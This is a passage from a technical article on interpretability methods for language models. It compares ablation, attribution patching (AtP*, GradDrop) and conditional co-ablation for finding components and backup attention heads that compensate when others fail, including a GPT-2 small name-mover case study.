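The paper's other problem is that the last event in a causal chain may not depend on the first. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, the eraser's output depends on the early head and the prediction depends on the eraser's output, yet removing the early head may change the prediction little. Showing that a component affects a second component, and that the second affects the prediction,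 therefore doesn't establish that the first matters to the prediction.

Conversely, a component can help build an important intermediate signal and still have little measurable effect on the output. An earlier study of how Pythia 70M continues numbered lists found an attention feature that promotes the next number, but did not show what activated it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on a logit difference. This revealed a chain of features that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

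To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends both ablating components when they are active and injecting high activations when they are not. Injection would identify B, because making it write 2 on the clean run raises the logit to 4. However, this would show only that B can promote "Mary", not that it does so when A fails. Any other head that can copy the name would pass the same test.

### The cost of ablating groups

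Ablating every combination of components would find all redundant causes, but there are far too many to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Its 36,864 MLP neurons form about 679 million pairs. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. Each step adds to the ablated set the component whose removal does the most further damage. In the two-component example, A and B both start with a score of zero, so their scores give no basis for picking either.

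Even single ablations can be too expensive in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, calculate that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and ablating each one requires a separate run. They study a faster approximation called attribution patching, or AtP, which estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each component's activation. If $c_i$ is the clean activation and $a$ the replacement, the estimated change is

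$$\hat I_i = (a - c_i)\cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial c_i}$$

The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the activation. Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of case where it wrongly gives an important component a score near zero. One occurs when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, where a small change to a query or key has almost no effect but the full replacement would have a larger one. Their corrected method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the computation after them.

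The other case is when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, which compensation tends to cause. Suppose a replacement directly lowers a logit by 2 and indirectly raises it by 1.9, for a total of −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is −0.005, a twentieth of the true value.

AtP\* handles cancellation with a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's *L* layers, each time ignoring any effect that passes through that layer's output. This is equivalent to holding the layer at its clean value. The final score is

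$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_i^{(\ell)}\big|$$

where $\hat I_i^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ held fixed. Taking absolute values prevents estimates of opposite sign from cancelling.

Suppose A and B are in different layers of a 12-layer model, and B always writes 2 minus what A writes. Plain AtP gives A a score of 0, because A's direct effect and its effect through B cancel. The estimate for A has a size of 2 when B's layer is held fixed, and 0 when any other layer is held fixed. GradDrop therefore scores A at 2/11, or about 0.18. B still scores 0, because its clean output is already zero and the replacement changes nothing.

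These results depend on how B responds to changes in A. If B did not respond to small changes and switched on only when A was completely missing, the gradient would include no effect through B. Plain AtP would then estimate a loss of 2, which is A's direct effect, although ablating A would change nothing.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and replacement activations from a prompt about Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the scores of three important neurons that plain AtP had ranked much too low. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, so later changes had offset most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to vary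 from prompt to prompt.

AtP\* still approximates single ablation, which Kramár and colleagues treat as the correct answer. They recommend using AtP\* to choose candidates and then ablating the highest-ranked ones individually. For a fully compensated component like A, this second step would return 0 and discard what GradDrop had found. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that compensation can make single ablation miss components that a direct effect would reveal. But they question whether researchers need a fast approximation for such components, since direct effects already take little compute.

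They also test less compute-intensive ways of ablating groups, such as ablating many random sets and comparing the average damage from sets that include a component with the average from sets that don't. If each set includes each component with probability *p*, this method gives both A and B a score of 2*p*. At *p* = 0.5, the score is 1, the same as the Shapley value. When the sets are small, the score is close to the single-ablation score of zero, because few sets contain both A and B. The method can reveal redundancy only if the sets are large enough, and large sets disturb the rest of the model more.

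### Conditional co-ablation

A search becomes much cheaper if the researcher already knows the primary components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, take a set of primary components and look for others that become more important after its removal. Let $z_S$ be the model's logits with the primary set $S$ ablated, $z_0$ its clean logits, and $u$ a candidate backup. The candidate's score is

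$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

The first term is the size of the candidate's ablation effect when the primary set is missing, and the second is the size of the same effect when the set is present. $\mathcal{E}$ measures this size as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its clean probability, and averages it over prompts. A change that shifts all logits equally has zero variance.

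In the two-component example, ablating B has no effect while A is present, but lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2 once A has been ablated. If the clean probability of "Mary" is 50%, B's score is the variance 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. An irrelevant component scores 0. Because the variance is never negative, a component that begins to harm the answer after the ablation can score as high as one that begins to help.

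Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find from single-component measurements on the intact model. They construct a model with a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*, both with an activation of 1. Its logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

where $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, $a_b$ is the activation of *b*, and $w$ is the change in logits that the primary set normally supplies. The activation of *n* doesn't appear in the formula.

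While the primary set is present, $q = 1$ and the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* does. Ablating *b* or *n* alone changes nothing, and the gradient for each is zero. Any score based on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect is therefore the same for *b* and *n*. Removing the primary set makes $q = 0$, so the bracket equals $a_b$. Ablating *b* then removes $w$ from the logits, while ablating *n* still changes nothing.

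The proof does not cover everything a researcher could compare in the intact model, such as the components' weights, where they attend, and whether they tend to be active at the same time as the primary set.

Gong and colleagues also show that the change in a candidate's effect after the removal equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set. With three primary heads, each candidate has seven such interactions: three in pairs, three in groups of three and one in a group of four. The method measures their sum without calculating them separately. The result is symmetrical for two components, so if a researcher supplied B as the primary set, A would appear to be the backup.

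### How well it recovers the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. They ranked the other 141 heads and checked the ranking against the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking would score 0.5.

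| Ranking | Uses the model with name movers | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Present | 0.603 |
| AtP | Present | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | Present | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | Ablated | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in AtP\* score | Both | 0.938 |
| Change in direct logit attribution | Both | 0.971 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers | Present | 0.93 |
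| Attention to the correct name | Present | 0.96 |

Comparing the two conditions seems to matter more than which measure is used, since AtP\* does nearly as well as conditional co-ablation when used the same way. The change in direct logit attribution does better than either, but it has an advantage here because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their direct effects after ablating the name movers. It also requires the researcher to specify the right and wrong names, which conditional co-ablation does not. The last two rows show that the intact model contains good evidence about the backups, though looking for attention to the correct name requires knowing what a name mover does.

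When there are few positives, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still contain many errors at the top. Only four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. Some of the apparent errors may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed. Gong and colleagues made a second list from attention patterns, weights and direct scores, without ablating the name movers. Two of its five heads were not among the original eight. Ahmad and colleagues also listed one of these two, L11H6, as a backup in their dose experiment.

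To check that the method responds to the right primary set and not just to damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth, effect on the logit difference and overall change in the logits. With these groups as the primary set, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the score to 0.74, while a single name mover alone gave 0.94.

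Freezing the normalisation scale raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983, so the backups' growth is not a side effect of rescaling. The result does not depend on zero ablation either, since the ROC-AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974 with averages, sampled outputs or random values as replacements.

### What the name movers' backups contribute

The direct scores show how closely the name movers resemble component A. The table gives contributions to the logit difference before and after Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name movers.

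| Heads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues attribute the small drop to the backups, whose contributions rose by 1.11, but the contributions of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, by 1.17. Those heads include the negative name movers, which also compensate.

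Zeroing the name movers and the eight backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30. The eleven heads' separate ablation effects add up to only 0.67, so single ablations would underestimate how much the model depends on the group. The joint effect is still much smaller than the 3.09 logits these heads contribute directly, probably because some of the remaining heads compensate too.

In another test, Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and then held other heads at their clean outputs. Holding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. The further drop was 0.57 for the documented backups and averaged 0.27 for random heads, with wide variation. For heads chosen because they were active together with the name movers, it was 1.97. A large drop therefore confirms that a set of heads contributes to the compensation,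 but doesn't show that the set matches the documented backups.

The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In twelve tests with different primary sets and prompts, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the compensation each head provided. Gong and colleagues also tried eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with four induction heads as the primary set and repeated random tokens as the task. They ablated the primary set along with either ten selected heads or ten random heads, and compared the damage. Selection by conditional co-ablation led to 6.70 times as much damage as random selection, averaged over model families, and selection by AtP\* led to 6.86 times as much. These models have no documented backups, so the comparison does not show which method identifies backups better.

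The method's main limitation is that someone has to supply the primary set. Single ablation is a poor way to find it, since a fully compensated component scores zero. Direct logit attribution would find A in the example and the name movers in GPT-2 small, but would miss primary components that act through other components. Once the set is known, the method takes modest compute. Ranking the 141 heads took 283 evaluations of the model on the prompts, not counting the clean run.

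### Choosing a measure

When a behaviour depends on heads writing directly to the output, it is reasonable to find the main contributors with direct logit attribution and then ablate them together. If the model still makes the same prediction, comparing the other components before and after the ablation can show which ones compensate. Holding those components at their clean values during the ablation tests whether the compensation depends on them. When the important components may act at earlier positions or through other components, the search has to begin with ablation or AtP\*.

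Kramár and colleagues expect gradient-based estimates to work better for heads and neurons than for whole layers, because replacing a layer's output is a larger change and the response is likely to be less linear. Models also have few enough layers that ordinary ablation is usually practical.

The purpose of the study determines which failures matter most. A direct score is not enough for someone who wants to disable a behaviour, because they need to know about backups even if those backups do nothing on the clean run. To explain how the model produced a particular answer, a researcher needs to know what each component wrote on that run, and a backup that wrote nothing is less relevant. For predicting how a model will generalise, Mueller recommends also including some components that affect only intermediate steps.

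| Question | Measure | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| What did this component add to the answer on this run? | Direct logit attribution | Misses components that work through others, and counts output that later components erase |
| Would the prediction change without this component? | Single ablation, with the replacement stated | Can be near zero when other components compensate |
| Does the prediction depend on this group? | Joint ablation | Requires a candidate group, and disturbs the model more as the group grows |
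| How should a group's effect be divided among its members? | Shapley value | Costly for large groups, and does not show which member acted on the clean run |
| What compensates when these components fail? | Conditional co-ablation, or the change in direct logit attribution | Requires a known primary set |
| Which of very many components are worth ablating? | AtP\* | Misses inactive backups, and follow-up by single ablation can discard compensated components |
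| What produces this intermediate signal? | Effect on a later component's activation, for example by path patching | The signal may not affect the prediction |
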